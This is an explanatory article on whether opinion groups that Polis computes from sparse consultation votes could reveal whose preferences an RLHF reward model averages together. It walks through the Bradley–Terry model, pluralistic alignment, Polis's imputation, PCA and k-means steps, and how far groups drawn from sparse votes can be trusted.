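# Can opinion groups in voting data reveal whose values a single reward model merges?

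## What are vote matrices, reward models and pluralistic alignment?

A chatbot's manner comes largely from a late stage of training in which people compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses those choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a single number for how preferable it is. That number combines the preferences of everyone who took part. If half of them would have rated a response high and the other half low, the score falls somewhere in between and doesn't show who held which view.

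Consultation platforms record opinions differently. On Polis, an open-source platform that public bodies in Taiwan, Finland and the Netherlands have used, participants vote on short statements, and each vote stays in the row of the person who cast it. An algorithm can then sort participants into opinion groups, sets of people who voted alike. These groups could be used to test whose preferences a reward model's scores reflect and whose have been lost. Whether this test can work depends first on what the two kinds of data contain.

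### Vote matrices

A vote matrix is a table with one row per participant and one column per statement. The developers of Polis, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, code an agree vote as +1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. A cell stays empty where the participant never saw the statement. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, explains the process with a toy conversation about whether cats or dogs make the better pet. With four invented participants, its matrix might look like this:

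| | Dogs are more loyal | Cats require less care | Rabbits are undervalued | I currently own a cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | −1 | | −1 |
| Ben | +1 | −1 | 0 | |
| Chloe | −1 | +1 | | +1 |
| Dev | −1 | | +1 | +1 |

The first column averages zero because two people agree and two disagree, but it would also average zero if all four had passed. The rows show that Ana and Ben also vote together on the second statement, against Chloe, which column totals can't show. Clustering uses such similarities between rows. The last column is a meta-statement, a fact about the participant that helps a reader interpret the groups afterwards.

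Real vote matrices are mostly empty. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran a Polis conversation about how an AI should behave, in which 1,002 American adults cast 38,252 votes and 275 statements survived moderation. Even if every vote had fallen on a surviving statement, about 86% of the cells would be empty. In *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) describe four consultations in which about 90,000 people cast about a million votes, roughly eleven each. They distinguish the incomplete table an analyst has from the full table of what every participant would say about every statement, which nobody observes.

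Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, call such a table a "will matrix" and describe it as the common core of Polis, Remesh (a consultation platform) and Community Notes (a crowdsourced fact-checking system). They warn against treating it as the will of the people, which in their view has no form independent of the procedure that elicits it. The table's rows include only people who accepted the organiser's invitation, and its columns include only statements that someone wrote and a moderator approved.

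### Reward models

A reward model takes a prompt *x* and a response *y* and returns one number, *r*(*x*, *y*). In the usual construction, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the developer takes a pretrained language model, removes its final layer and attaches a part that outputs a single score. The training data are triples: a prompt, the response that the judge preferred ($y_w$) and the response that the judge turned down ($y_l$). To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference of their scores:

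$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}$$

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Adding ten points to every score changes nothing, so comparisons can only ever pin down differences. Training is a search for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher scores on average, with a penalty for straying too far from the model it started as. (Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly.)

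The formula allows for inconsistency, since a person may choose A today and B tomorrow, but it has no term for who is choosing. If 70 of 100 judges prefer A to B, the best-fitting scores put A about 0.85 points ahead. The gap would be the same if all 100 judges were wavering and each had a 70% chance of picking A. The scores are therefore enough for a developer who cares only about the average, but they can't show whether 30 people firmly want B.

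*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) sets out three assumptions that make the pooling look harmless: each person has a preference, the task captures it, and aggregation recovers the true signal when people disagree. The paper argues that these hold to varying degrees and that some recorded choices have no preference behind them. Some of the disagreement in such data is therefore noise, though apparently the smaller part. An analysis cited in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) found disagreement in over 30% of the examples in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to annotation error. Some of the remaining cases may still reflect weak or passing preferences.

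### Rows and pooled comparisons

The difference that matters most for the proposed test is whether the data show which judgments came from the same person. A Polis export is anonymous, but each row still groups one person's votes. Reward training usually discards that link. In the standard set-up, as *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) formalizes it, each annotator has their own reward function, the procedure draws one annotator at random for each comparison, and the algorithm turns the resulting choices into one reward function for everybody.

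Public datasets vary in how much information they keep. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compare their own dataset, Community Alignment, with Anthropic's HH data, an early and widely used set of judgements on helpfulness and harmlessness, and PRISM, a later dataset that aimed for a varied pool of annotators.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Shows which annotator chose? | Annotators per prompt |
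|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 | 115 | No | 1 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | Yes | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | Yes | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

The 115 people behind HH made almost 1,500 comparisons each on average, far more than the number of votes a typical Polis participant casts. These would give a vote matrix long rows, but the published data do not show who made which comparison. PRISM does identify its annotators, but no two of them judged the same item, so a matrix made from it would have only one entry per column and no way to compare two people directly. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found both problems among four datasets when looking for data on disagreement between annotators. PRISM lacked the overlap, and HelpSteer2 lacked the identities. Xu and colleagues note that an update to HelpSteer2 includes the individual annotations, so at least some of the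 missing data is missing because publishers chose not to release it.

Pooling annotators' judgments can hide disagreements between groups even when the groups' average results match. MultiPref has both crowdworkers and screened experts judge the same pairs of responses. Jha took the 2,885 pairs on which each pool agreed internally and found that the two pools preferred opposite responses on 9.2% of them. Yet both pools ranked the six language models that wrote the responses in the same order. Jha suspects that reward models, which learn from individual comparisons, inherit the divergence, but tested only language models acting as judges. Experts and crowdworkers are also not opinion groups, since the dataset's creators sorted them in advance.

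Polis and preference data also differ in who supplies the options. Polis participants can add a statement when their view is missing. In preference data, language models normally write the options, and a judge can only choose among them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that affirms their faith and others want a secular one, but if the model never offers the religious reply, no number of comparisons will show that anyone wanted it. When the researchers sampled sets of four responses from 21 models, most sets contained no response that leaned towards traditional values. A reward model can therefore miss a group's values either because training averaged the group's choices away or because the group was never offered a response that reflected those values.

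### Pluralistic alignment

If a developer finds that a reward model has merged several groups, the right response depends on the goal. One possible goal is pluralistic alignment, which means building AI that serves people with different values rather than one averaged set of values. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, argue that RLHF implicitly fits models to the average preference and so treats human variation as noise. They define three ways a model could be pluralistic instead. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate all three with the question of whether the city should expand car-free streets.

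An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. Here, those might be expanding broadly, expanding with exemptions, and keeping current access. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Judging this badly leads to false balance, where the model presents a fringe view as equal to a well-supported one.

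A steerable model adopts a perspective that someone specifies. If it is told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, its answer to the street question should follow from that priority. Someone has to decide which perspectives are available, and a perspective as broad as a nationality can lead the model to stereotype.

A distributional model matches the spread of answers in a population. If 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model gives those answers at those rates. Wu and Bodhwani write the condition as

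$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

where *M* is the model, *H* the humans and *g* the chosen population. This suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey. It is less attractive in a general assistant, which would voice harmful opinions as often as the population does, and for which nobody has settled who the population is.

A model can achieve one kind of pluralism without achieving another. For example, it can list all three positions on car-free streets without indicating that half the city supports one of them. Research has also covered the kinds unevenly. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by the kind of pluralism they address and the people they measure it against, counting a paper more than once if it covered several combinations. Of the resulting entries, 18 are distributional, 16 are steerable and only 4 are Overton.

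### Three kinds of group

Much of the difficulty ahead comes from the word "group", which has three meanings here. An opinion group is a set of participants that a clustering algorithm puts together because they voted alike. A demographic group is people who share an attribute such as age, sex or country. A value group is people who share values that explain their judgements.

Two residents may both vote to keep the streets open to cars, one because her shop needs deliveries and the other because he cannot walk far. An algorithm that groups people only by votes like this one will put them together, whether or not they share any values. Wu and Bodhwani point out that demographic labels also do not show why any particular person holds a belief. Zhang and colleagues studied values more directly. They had 15,000 people in five countries choose between responses written to express opposite ends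 of known value dimensions, such as traditional versus secular-rational, and found wide variation within every country.

### The parts of an audit

No published study appears to have clustered voters by their votes and then tested a reward model against the clusters. Huang and colleagues computed opinion groups with Polis, but used them to select the written principles on which they trained a language model. To detect sexism in text, *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) clusters annotators by their labels, which is close to clustering voters. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) checks personalised reward models group by group, but its groups are cohorts labelled by century, not clusters of voters. Suitable data are starting to appear. OpenAI has released CoVal, for which about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked responses to contested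 prompts and proposed criteria for a good answer.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) comes closest to the whole audit, testing seven open reward models against demographic groups. Elle had each model score every answer option for questions from American opinion surveys, converted the scores into percentages with the same exponential formula that underlies Bradley–Terry, and compared those percentages with the real answers of 60 groups. The models differed considerably in how closely they matched people overall, but they tended to match the same groups best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The conversion needs some care, because a model whose scores are more spread out will produce more lopsided percentages even when it ranks the answers in the same order.

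Elle's arithmetic does not require the groups to be demographic. An auditor could use an opinion group instead of an age bracket, provided its members had also answered questions that a reward model can score.

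## How does Polis turn votes into opinion groups?

Small and colleagues describe how Polis groups participants by their votes. It fills the gaps in the vote matrix, compresses the matrix into a two-dimensional map and looks for clusters of participants on that map. Polis repeats this process while people are still voting and uses the results to decide which statement to show each of them next.

The toy pet conversation is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose that Eva and Finn join the original four participants, and that the conversation consists of two of the old statements and a new one about vets. Three votes are missing:

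| | Dogs are more loyal | Cats require less care | Every pet should see a vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Ben | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Eva | +1 | | +1 |
| Chloe | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Dev | −1 | | +1 |
| Finn | | +1 | +1 |
| *Mean of the votes cast* | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

### Filling the gaps

Polis first drops participants who have voted fewer than seven times, because people with very few votes would otherwise clump together in the middle of the map. Small and colleagues call this threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and say they chose it from experience. Gelauff, who read the source code, notes that Polis also keeps people who have voted on every statement open to them, and that it exempts very small conversations. Without an exemption, nobody in the pet example would qualify. In a 2015 Taiwanese conversation about whether Uber should be legal, 1,238 of the nearly 2,000 participants remained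 after moderation and the seven-vote cut, and the others were not placed in any opinion group.

Polis also sets the columns for rejected statements and meta-statements to zero, so statements such as "I currently own a cat" have no influence on the groups.

Polis next fills in missing votes with estimates, a step called imputation, because the mapping method needs a number in every cell. Each empty cell gets the mean of the votes that other people cast on that statement. Finn never voted on whether dogs are more loyal, so he gets 0.2. The mean is about as neutral as a number can be, because the mapping method first subtracts each column's mean. Finn's 0.2 then becomes zero and doesn't move him in any direction.

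The imputed value of 0.2 is still a guess, and probably a bad one here. It represents weak agreement that dogs are more loyal, but Chloe, the only other person who prefers cats on the second statement, disagrees. An estimate based on people who vote like Finn would be −1. Mean imputation ignores this similarity, although the whole procedure is meant to find similarities between voters.

Polis counts a pass as 0, whereas it places someone who never saw the statement exactly at the average. On a popular statement with a mean of 0.8, a pass therefore puts a person well to the disagreeing side of average. A few of the recorded votes are also automatic. According to Gelauff, Polis enters an agreement on behalf of whoever submits a statement.

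### Drawing the map

After the Uber conversation's moderators had finished, 98 statements were left. Each participant was therefore a point in a space with 98 dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces that space to a few dimensions while keeping as much of the variation as it can. It finds the weighted combination of statements on which participants differ most, and this becomes the horizontal axis of the map. The vertical axis is the combination that captures the most of what remains, at right angles to the horizontal one. A participant's position on an axis is

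$$z_i = \sum_j w_j\,(v_{ij} - \bar{v}_j)$$

where $v_{ij}$ is participant *i*'s vote on statement *j*, $\bar{v}_j$ is that statement's mean, and $w_j$ is the statement's weight on the axis, known as its loading.

For the pet conversation, the horizontal loadings are 0.756 for the dog statement, −0.655 for the cat statement and 0 for the vet statement. Ana's position is (0.756 × 0.8) + (−0.655 × −1) = 1.26. Chloe is on the opposite side, at −1.56. Finn's missing vote counts as zero, so only his vote on the cat statement affects his position, which is −0.66, closer to the center than Chloe's.

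The vet statement has no weight because everyone voted the same way on it. PCA uses only differences between participants' votes, so a belief they all share has no influence on the groups, however much it matters to them. The wording of the statements has no direct influence either. Small and colleagues point out that Polis does no language processing, which is why it worked in Traditional Chinese without changes. Ten near-copies of a divisive statement will therefore pull the axes towards that one dispute, since the calculation treats each copy as a separate statement.

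A two-dimensional map is easy to display, but it can leave out most of the variation in the votes. In the Uber conversation, the horizontal axis captured 22% of the variance and the vertical axis 6.2%, so the map left out almost three-quarters of it. Some of the missing variation was surely idiosyncrasy or careless clicking, but some may have been real disagreement along other dimensions, which clustering on the map can't find.

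The imputed votes cause a further problem. Every missing vote contributes zero, so people who have voted little end up near the centre even if their opinions are extreme. To correct for this, Polis multiplies each participant's position by

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{C_p}}$$

where *C* is the number of statements and $C_p$ is how many of them the participant has voted on. Anyone who has voted on everything stays put. Finn, with two votes out of three, moves outwards by a factor of 1.22, from −0.66 to −0.80. Someone with seven votes out of 98 moves outwards by a factor of 3.7.

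The reasoning is that a person who has answered a quarter of the statements has shown only about a quarter of the variation they might eventually show. Small and colleagues first tried the plain ratio $C/C_p$ but found it too strong, because it in effect assumes that a person's later votes will follow the first few. They took the square root to weaken it. They say the correction can still overshoot, because Polis tends to show people the most divisive statements first, and those early votes already carry much of the information. They also reported a bug that counted rejected statements as if participants had voted on them, which pushed the factor towards 1 and weakened the correction in heavily moderated conversations.

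### Finding the groups

Polis looks for groups on the corrected map with k-means, a simple clustering algorithm. It starts with *K* provisional centres, assigns every participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Polis runs it twice. The first run uses *K* = 100, mainly for speed, because a browser can redraw a hundred small clusters more easily than thousands of individuals. The second run combines those clusters into the opinion groups that participants see.

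Someone has to tell k-means how many groups to find. Polis tries every number from two to five and compares the results with the silhouette coefficient, a score for how close points lie to their own cluster compared with the nearest other cluster. For each point,

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where *a* is the average distance to the other members of its own cluster and *b* is the average distance to the members of the nearest other one. A score near 1 means a snug fit, a score near 0 means that the point could as easily belong next door, and a negative score suggests that it is in the wrong place.

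In the pet conversation, two groups give an average score of 0.56 and three give 0.42. The best division puts Ana, Ben and Eva in group A and Chloe, Dev and Finn in group B. Ana fits well, with a score of 0.80. Finn's score is only 0.25, and the main reason is the vote he didn't cast. (With six people, the software would not even try three groups, since Gelauff found a rule in the code that lowers the upper limit in tiny conversations.)

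The silhouette coefficient needs at least two clusters to compare, so this selection would split even a population with no real divisions into two or more groups. It also can't return six groups, however people vote.

Early in a conversation, a few new votes can change the best number of groups, and a display that kept switching between two and four would confuse people. Polis therefore accepts a new number only after it scores best four times in a row. It also starts each recalculation from the previous axes and cluster centres to save computing time. As a result, the groups depend on the order of events as well as the final votes, and Gelauff could not reproduce the exported groups from the exported votes.

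### Describing the groups

At this point a group is only a list of participants. To describe what its members think, Polis goes back to the votes that people actually cast and leaves the imputed ones aside. For a group *g*, a statement *c* and a type of vote *v*, it estimates the probability that a member votes that way as

$$P_v(g,c) = \frac{1 + N_v(g,c)}{2 + N(g,c)}$$

where $N_v(g,c)$ counts the members who cast vote *v* and $N(g,c)$ counts the members who voted on the statement at all. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the nonprofit organisation behind Polis, explains the added 1 and 2. They set the estimate to one half when nobody has voted, prevent division by zero, and keep a handful of votes from producing an extreme figure. Three agreements out of three give 0.8, and thirty out of thirty give 0.97. The starting value of one half suits a choice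 between two options better than it suits agree, disagree and pass, since with no votes the three estimates add up to 1.5. The excess soon shrinks as votes come in.

Representativeness measures how strongly a vote distinguishes a group from everybody else:

$$R_v(g,c) = \frac{P_v(g,c)}{P_v(\bar{g},c)}$$

Here $\bar{g}$ means all participants outside the group. All three members of group A agree that dogs are more loyal, and neither of the two voters in group B does. The estimates are 4/5 = 0.8 for group A and 1/4 = 0.25 for group B, so agreement is 3.2 times as likely in group A.

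Polis chooses a group's typical statements by multiplying the ratio by a test statistic, because a ratio of 3.2 from five votes is weak evidence. The statistic grows as chance becomes a less plausible explanation for the difference. The Computational Democracy Project's *Representative Comments* calls the product a "mashup number" that combines the size of an effect with confidence in it. Polis looks for statements that the group distinctively agrees with. If there are none, it uses statements that the group distinctively disagrees with.

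The other score, group-aware consensus, identifies statements that appeal to every group. It is the product of the estimated probabilities of agreement over the set *G* of all groups:

$$C(c) = \prod_{g \in G} P_{\text{agree}}(g,c)$$

For the three statements about pets, the results are:

| Statement | Group A | Group B | Representativeness for A | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs are more loyal | 3 of 3 agree: 0.80 | 0 of 2 agree: 0.25 | 3.2 | 0.20 |
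| Cats require less care | 0 of 2 agree: 0.25 | 2 of 2 agree: 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Every pet should see a vet | 3 of 3 agree: 0.80 | 3 of 3 agree: 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Three of the five people who voted on the dog statement agree with it, so it would win a majority vote, but its consensus score is low because one group rejects it. The Computational Democracy Project intends this as protection against the tyranny of the majority, and it applies regardless of a group's size. If one group has 900 people and another has 100, a statement with 95% support in the large group and 10% in the small one has almost 87% support overall but scores about 0.1. A statement with 75% support in each group scores 0.56.

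Because the score multiplies the groups' approval rates, it can rank a statement that most of the larger group doesn't approve above one that has majority support in both groups. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two groups of 70 and 30 people and a statement that 60 of the 100 approve. If 60% of each group approves, the product is 0.36. If 30 people from each group approve, the rates are 43% and 100%, and the product is 0.43. The product rises with the number of pairs of approvers from different groups: 42 × 18 = 756 in the first case and 30 × 30 = 900 in the second. Remesh scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group, so it would rank the two cases in the opposite order.

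A statement's score also depends on the number of groups. If a statement has an estimated 80% chance of agreement in every group, it scores 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five, so scores from different conversations aren't directly comparable. Clustering the same votes differently can also change how statements rank. Blair and colleagues think it is a mistake to rely on any single division. They propose using each statement to divide participants into those who approve of it and everyone else, scoring how well another statement bridges that divide, and averaging over all the divides. Their method needs no clusters, unlike an audit that starts from opinion groups or the consensus score that Huang and colleagues used to choose principles for their language model.

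### Choosing the next statement

Few participants will work through hundreds of statements, so the software has to decide which ones each person sees. It draws the next statement at random, with odds proportional to a priority score:

$$\text{Priority}(c) = \left[P_{\text{agree}}(c)\,\bigl(1 - P_{\text{pass}}(c)\bigr)\,\bigl(1 + E(c)\bigr)\,\bigl(1 + 2^{\,3 - N(c)/5}\bigr)\right]^2$$

The probabilities here cover all participants. *E*(*c*) is the statement's extremity, which is how far from the centre of the map a person would land if they had agreed with that statement and voted on nothing else. Statements with a high extremity help to place people, so Polis shows them more often. The last factor favours new statements, starting at 9, falling to 5 after five votes and 3 after ten, and then approaching 1.

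Polis shows a statement less often when many people pass on it, on the theory that the statement is unclear or irrelevant. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* mentions an open debate about whether this also shows expert opinions too rarely, since people may pass on them because of the technical language.

The formula also gives higher priority to statements that voters agree with. Gelauff calculates that, at equal extremity, a statement whose first ten voters all agreed has 121 times the priority of one whose first ten voters all disagreed. After thirty votes, the ratio is 961. This matters for an audit of suppressed viewpoints. If a small minority submits a statement and the first people to see it are from the majority and reject it, Polis will show it to fewer people, including fewer members of the minority. The vote matrix will then contain less information that could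 distinguish the minority. High extremity partly offsets this.

Polis has not always used the formula. Gelauff reports that every statement had equal priority until January 2018, and again from March 2025 to July 2026 because a bug disabled the weighting. The pattern of missing votes in a Polis dataset therefore depends partly on when the conversation took place.

### What counts as an opinion group

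In the Uber conversation, the procedure worked much as its designers hoped, producing one group in favour of Uber and one against. Statements typical of the opponents concerned public safety and unfair competition with taxis, while those typical of the supporters praised Uber's service and drivers. Both groups wanted fair regulation and compulsory liability insurance. Small changes in wording made a difference, as the opponents rejected the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners but accepted that taxi services could improve. The vertical axis seemed to reflect attitudes to regulation and had little to do with views on Uber. A person's group label therefore gives a good idea of their view of Uber but very little idea of how much regulation they wanted.

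The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* defines an opinion group as any participants who have similar opinions on some or all of the topics in a conversation. An organiser could define groups by hand, from the answers to a few chosen statements. The page also allows a more ambitious use of the term, for hypothetical "real world" types of opinion that drive people's votes. K-means can't check whether such types exist, because it divides an even spread of opinion as readily as two separate camps.

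The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* says that "there is no one 'right way' to detect opinion groups within a conversation." It describes k-means as very limited in the patterns it can find compared with newer methods, but defends it as predictable and easy to interpret. Those priorities are sensible for a tool meant to show participants where they stand and what they have in common, but an auditor has a different purpose and may need a different method. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) finds that, with very few exceptions, nobody has studied which algorithms platforms like Polis ought to use. It argues that a fair picture of a debate needs a mathematical definition before anyone can judge whether an algorithm provides one.

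Other programmers have rebuilt the procedure in ways that make alternatives easier to try. The best documented version is Red Dwarf, an open-source Python library intended for curious citizens as well as researchers to inspect. It now computes the groups for two similar platforms, Agora and the Finnish service Voxit. Its *API Reference* lists the original steps as defaults, along with alternatives for several of them. PaCMAP or LocalMAP can replace PCA for drawing the map, and can capture curved patterns that PCA would flatten. HDBSCAN can replace k-means. It groups people by dense regions of the map, needs no preset number of groups, and can leave a person like Finn unassigned, whereas k-means puts everyone in a group. An auditor can also fix the number of groups in advance and run the same votes through each variant to see which people stay together.

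## How far can groups found from sparse votes be trusted?

The most direct evidence that two participants think alike comes from the statements on which both of them voted. When votes are sparse, there are few such statements. Suppose that everyone votes on 34 of 275 statements, close to the average in Huang and colleagues' conversation about AI. If the choice of statements is random, each statement Ana has voted on has a 34/275 chance of being one that Ben has voted on too. On average they share

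$$\frac{34 \times 34}{275} \approx 4.2$$

statements. Four shared votes are weak evidence. Two people who would agree on 80% of all the statements still have an 18% chance of matching on two or fewer of the four. Two people who would agree on only half have a 31% chance of matching on three or more. At Polis's seven-vote minimum, the expected overlap drops to 0.18, and about five pairs in six share nothing.

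Votes in real conversations can be this sparse. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022), in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, report an average of 10.57 votes per participant on the 197 statements in the Taiwanese Uber conversation, which gives an expected overlap of about 0.6 statements. The totals that Lequeu and colleagues list for the same conversation give an average of 26 votes and an expected overlap of 3.4 statements. The counting methods evidently differed, but both overlaps are low.

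Polis places each person on a map whose axes come from everybody's votes, rather than comparing people pair by pair, so sparse votes are less of a problem. With 1,002 participants casting 34 votes each, about 15 people will have voted on both of any two statements, and twice as many participants would make that about 30. Recruiting more people therefore improves the axes, but it adds no information about Ana, whose position still depends on her own 34 votes.

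### What sparse votes do to distances

Ana's 241 missing votes contribute zero to her position, so before any correction she lands on average only 12% as far from the centre as a full set of votes would put her. Polis then multiplies her position by √(275/34), or about 2.8, which brings her to 35%. In general, if votes are missing at random, the corrected position averages

$$\sqrt{\frac{C_p}{C}} \times \text{the position with every vote cast}$$

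where $C_p$ is the number of statements the participant has voted on and *C* is the total. Someone with exactly Ana's opinions who has voted on half the statements averages 71%. Two people who agree about everything can therefore land far apart because one of them kept voting for longer, and k-means may put them in different groups.

The correction magnifies random error as well as real differences of opinion. Suppose someone sides with one camp on 60% of 275 evenly contested, equally weighted statements. If she votes on 34 randomly chosen statements, there is about a 7% chance that most of her votes will match the other camp, which puts her on the wrong side of the map. If she votes on only seven, the chance is 29%, and the correction then multiplies her misplaced position by 6.3.

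Small and colleagues call their treatment of missing data "somewhat ad hoc" and note that it corrects for people with few votes but not for statements with few votes. If hardly anyone has seen a statement, its column is almost entirely imputed averages, so the statement has little influence on the axes even if it would divide people sharply.

Clustering algorithms can find patterns even when participants have not seen every statement, as the Computational Democracy Project's *Sparse Matrix* says, but Polis's algorithm would also find at least two groups in random votes. An auditor needs to know how much the groups depend on the participants and how much on missing votes and the software.

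### The record of 119 conversations

The broadest evidence so far comes from Gelauff, who searched the web for public Polis data, obtained 271 usable datasets and analysed the 119 with at least 100 voters and a single clear voting period. They contain 6.9 million votes.

The conversations fall into two main types. In some, which Gelauff calls exhaustible, people can reach the end of the list of statements, and the median participant voted on 93% of those available at the time. In open-ended conversations, where the list keeps growing, the median participant voted on 15%. Effort explains little of this difference, since median participants cast 33 votes in exhaustible conversations and 27 in open-ended ones, and spent just under four minutes voting in both. If everyone in a conversation had the same statements available, two typical participants would both have voted on about 31 statements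 in an exhaustible conversation and about four in an open-ended one.

Across all the conversations, a quarter of participants cast six votes or fewer in their first session, and only 8.5% are known to have returned for a second. The people in that quarter who did not return cast too few votes to be placed in an opinion group, unless they had reached the end of a very short list of items to vote on.

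Gelauff also compared the number of groups Polis reported with the number its rules would choose from the final votes alone. The recalculation used Polis's settings and differed only in not starting from the previous result.

| Share of conversations with | Two groups | Three groups | Four groups | Five groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polis's reported number (114 conversations) | 74.6% | 17.5% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
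| Gelauff's recalculation (112 conversations) | 62.5% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 10.7% |

The two methods found the same number of groups in 70 of 112 conversations. The recalculation found more groups in 33 and fewer in 9. Random starting points do not explain the differences, since repeated runs with different starting points gave identical results 97.8% of the time. Gelauff does not claim that the recomputed numbers are more correct, but the comparison shows that the number of groups, which official reports and press coverage often lead with, can depend on the order in which votes arrived.

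Polis cannot report fewer than two groups, so a conversation with no real camps could still be counted as having two. The table doesn't distinguish such conversations from those with two real camps, so it can't show that most publics divide into two camps.

Analyses that agree on the number of groups may still disagree on who belongs to them. The export contains the engine's final state but not the earlier states that led to it, which is partly why Gelauff could not reproduce the group assignments. An auditor who downloads the group labels has to trust them or replace them.

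### Why the gaps are not random

Several factors affect who votes on what, and some are related to people's opinions. The calculations above assumed instead that votes are missing at random, in which case the gaps would add error without favouring anyone.

Which statements people vote on depends partly on when they join. Small and colleagues note that early participants never see later statements unless they return, and that early statements have longer to collect votes. If an organiser invites taxi drivers in the first week and passengers in the second, the two groups will have voted on partly different statements.

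Routing can also distort the groups, because Polis favours statements that early voters accept. For example, a conversation might have a majority of 80 people and a minority of 20. A member of the minority submits a statement that the whole minority would support and the whole majority would oppose, and the first ten people to see it come from the majority. The statement's column then holds ten disagreements and the author's automatic agreement, with a mean of about −0.8. If Polis rarely shows the statement again, it fills in −0.8 for the other 19 members of the minority, and the statement does almost nothing to separate them from the majority.

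The 2025–2026 bug switched off this weighting, so conversations from that period, like those from before 2018, did not favour popular statements. Their gaps should therefore be closer to random, which may make them better choices for an auditor selecting among old datasets. Gelauff suggests using the bug period as a natural experiment on the effects of routing, provided that researchers can tell which conversations the bug affected.

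Participants also affect the pattern by deciding when to stop voting. Gelauff found that people take about 10% longer to vote on a statement when they disagree with the majority than when they agree with it. Disagreeing votes were slower in 153 of 155 conversations. If dissenters spend the same few minutes as everyone else, they will vote on slightly fewer statements, though Gelauff did not test this.

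Moderators also remove data when they reject statements. Gelauff counted 180,944 votes on statements that moderators later rejected, and participants had actively cast 89% of those votes. The rejected statements drew more passes than other statements with similar numbers of votes, but not significantly more disagreement, so moderators seem to have mainly removed statements that people found unclear or irrelevant. Still, rejecting a minority's statement removes evidence that the minority exists.

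Polis automatically records authors as agreeing with their own statements. This also puts doubtful votes into the matrix, since a person may submit a view to see what others think of it. Gelauff tested these votes by predicting authors' opinions of their own statements from their earlier votes on statements that tended to attract similar responses. Gelauff could make this prediction for 6,980 participant-written statements, and it was disagreement for 18.5% of them. The method is rough, and some of those predictions are surely wrong. As a check, Gelauff also predicted each author's opinion of the next statement they voted on. Predicted support was only slightly higher for authors' own statements. The automatic votes matter most for people who cast few others.

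Some statistical methods account for missing votes that carry information. *A Bayesian Model for Co-clustering Ordinal Data with Informative Missing Entries* (2024) groups voters and items while modelling why entries are missing, and applies the method to US Senate votes. But only 3.37% of those votes were missing, and the paper's simulations removed 5% or 15% of entries. In an open-ended Polis conversation, perhaps 85% of votes are missing.

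### Does predicting the missing votes help?

A better method than filling gaps with column averages might be to predict each missing vote from the person's other votes or the wording of the statements. Lequeu and colleagues tested whether such predictions preserve the groups. They used 14 consultations, seven from Polis, three from Remesh and four from the French platform Make.org, and kept only agree and disagree votes.

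The researchers tested most of the usual methods for predicting votes. Collaborative filtering predicts a vote from people with similar voting records, or from statements that attracted similar votes. Nearest-neighbour methods copy the person's vote on the statement closest in meaning. Factorization machines learn a set of numbers for each person and each statement, then combine the two sets to predict whether the person will agree. The researchers also tried a neural network that treats votes as links between people and statements, and on three smaller datasets they asked a language model to predict the votes.

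To measure what they call community stability, they clustered the participants with at least ten votes, using the silhouette coefficient to choose the number of clusters. They then filled in the whole matrix, clustered the same people into the same number of clusters and compared the results with the adjusted Rand index. The index is based on how many pairs of people are grouped together in both clusterings or separated in both. Identical clusterings score 100, and random ones score about 0.

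The best method averaged 22.9. Accuracy in predicting individual votes explained only about 14% of the variation in stability. The neural network was the most accurate method overall but came fifth on stability.

A method can predict votes accurately without finding stable groups, because it can be right about most people while ignoring a minority. If 90 people vote one way on everything and 10 vote the opposite way, predicting the majority's vote for everyone is right 90% of the time but misses the smaller group entirely. A method can also make the opposite error and find groups that don't exist. Revel and Pénigaud relay an observation that the model behind Community Notes appears to spread users towards two poles even when the votes contain no such division.

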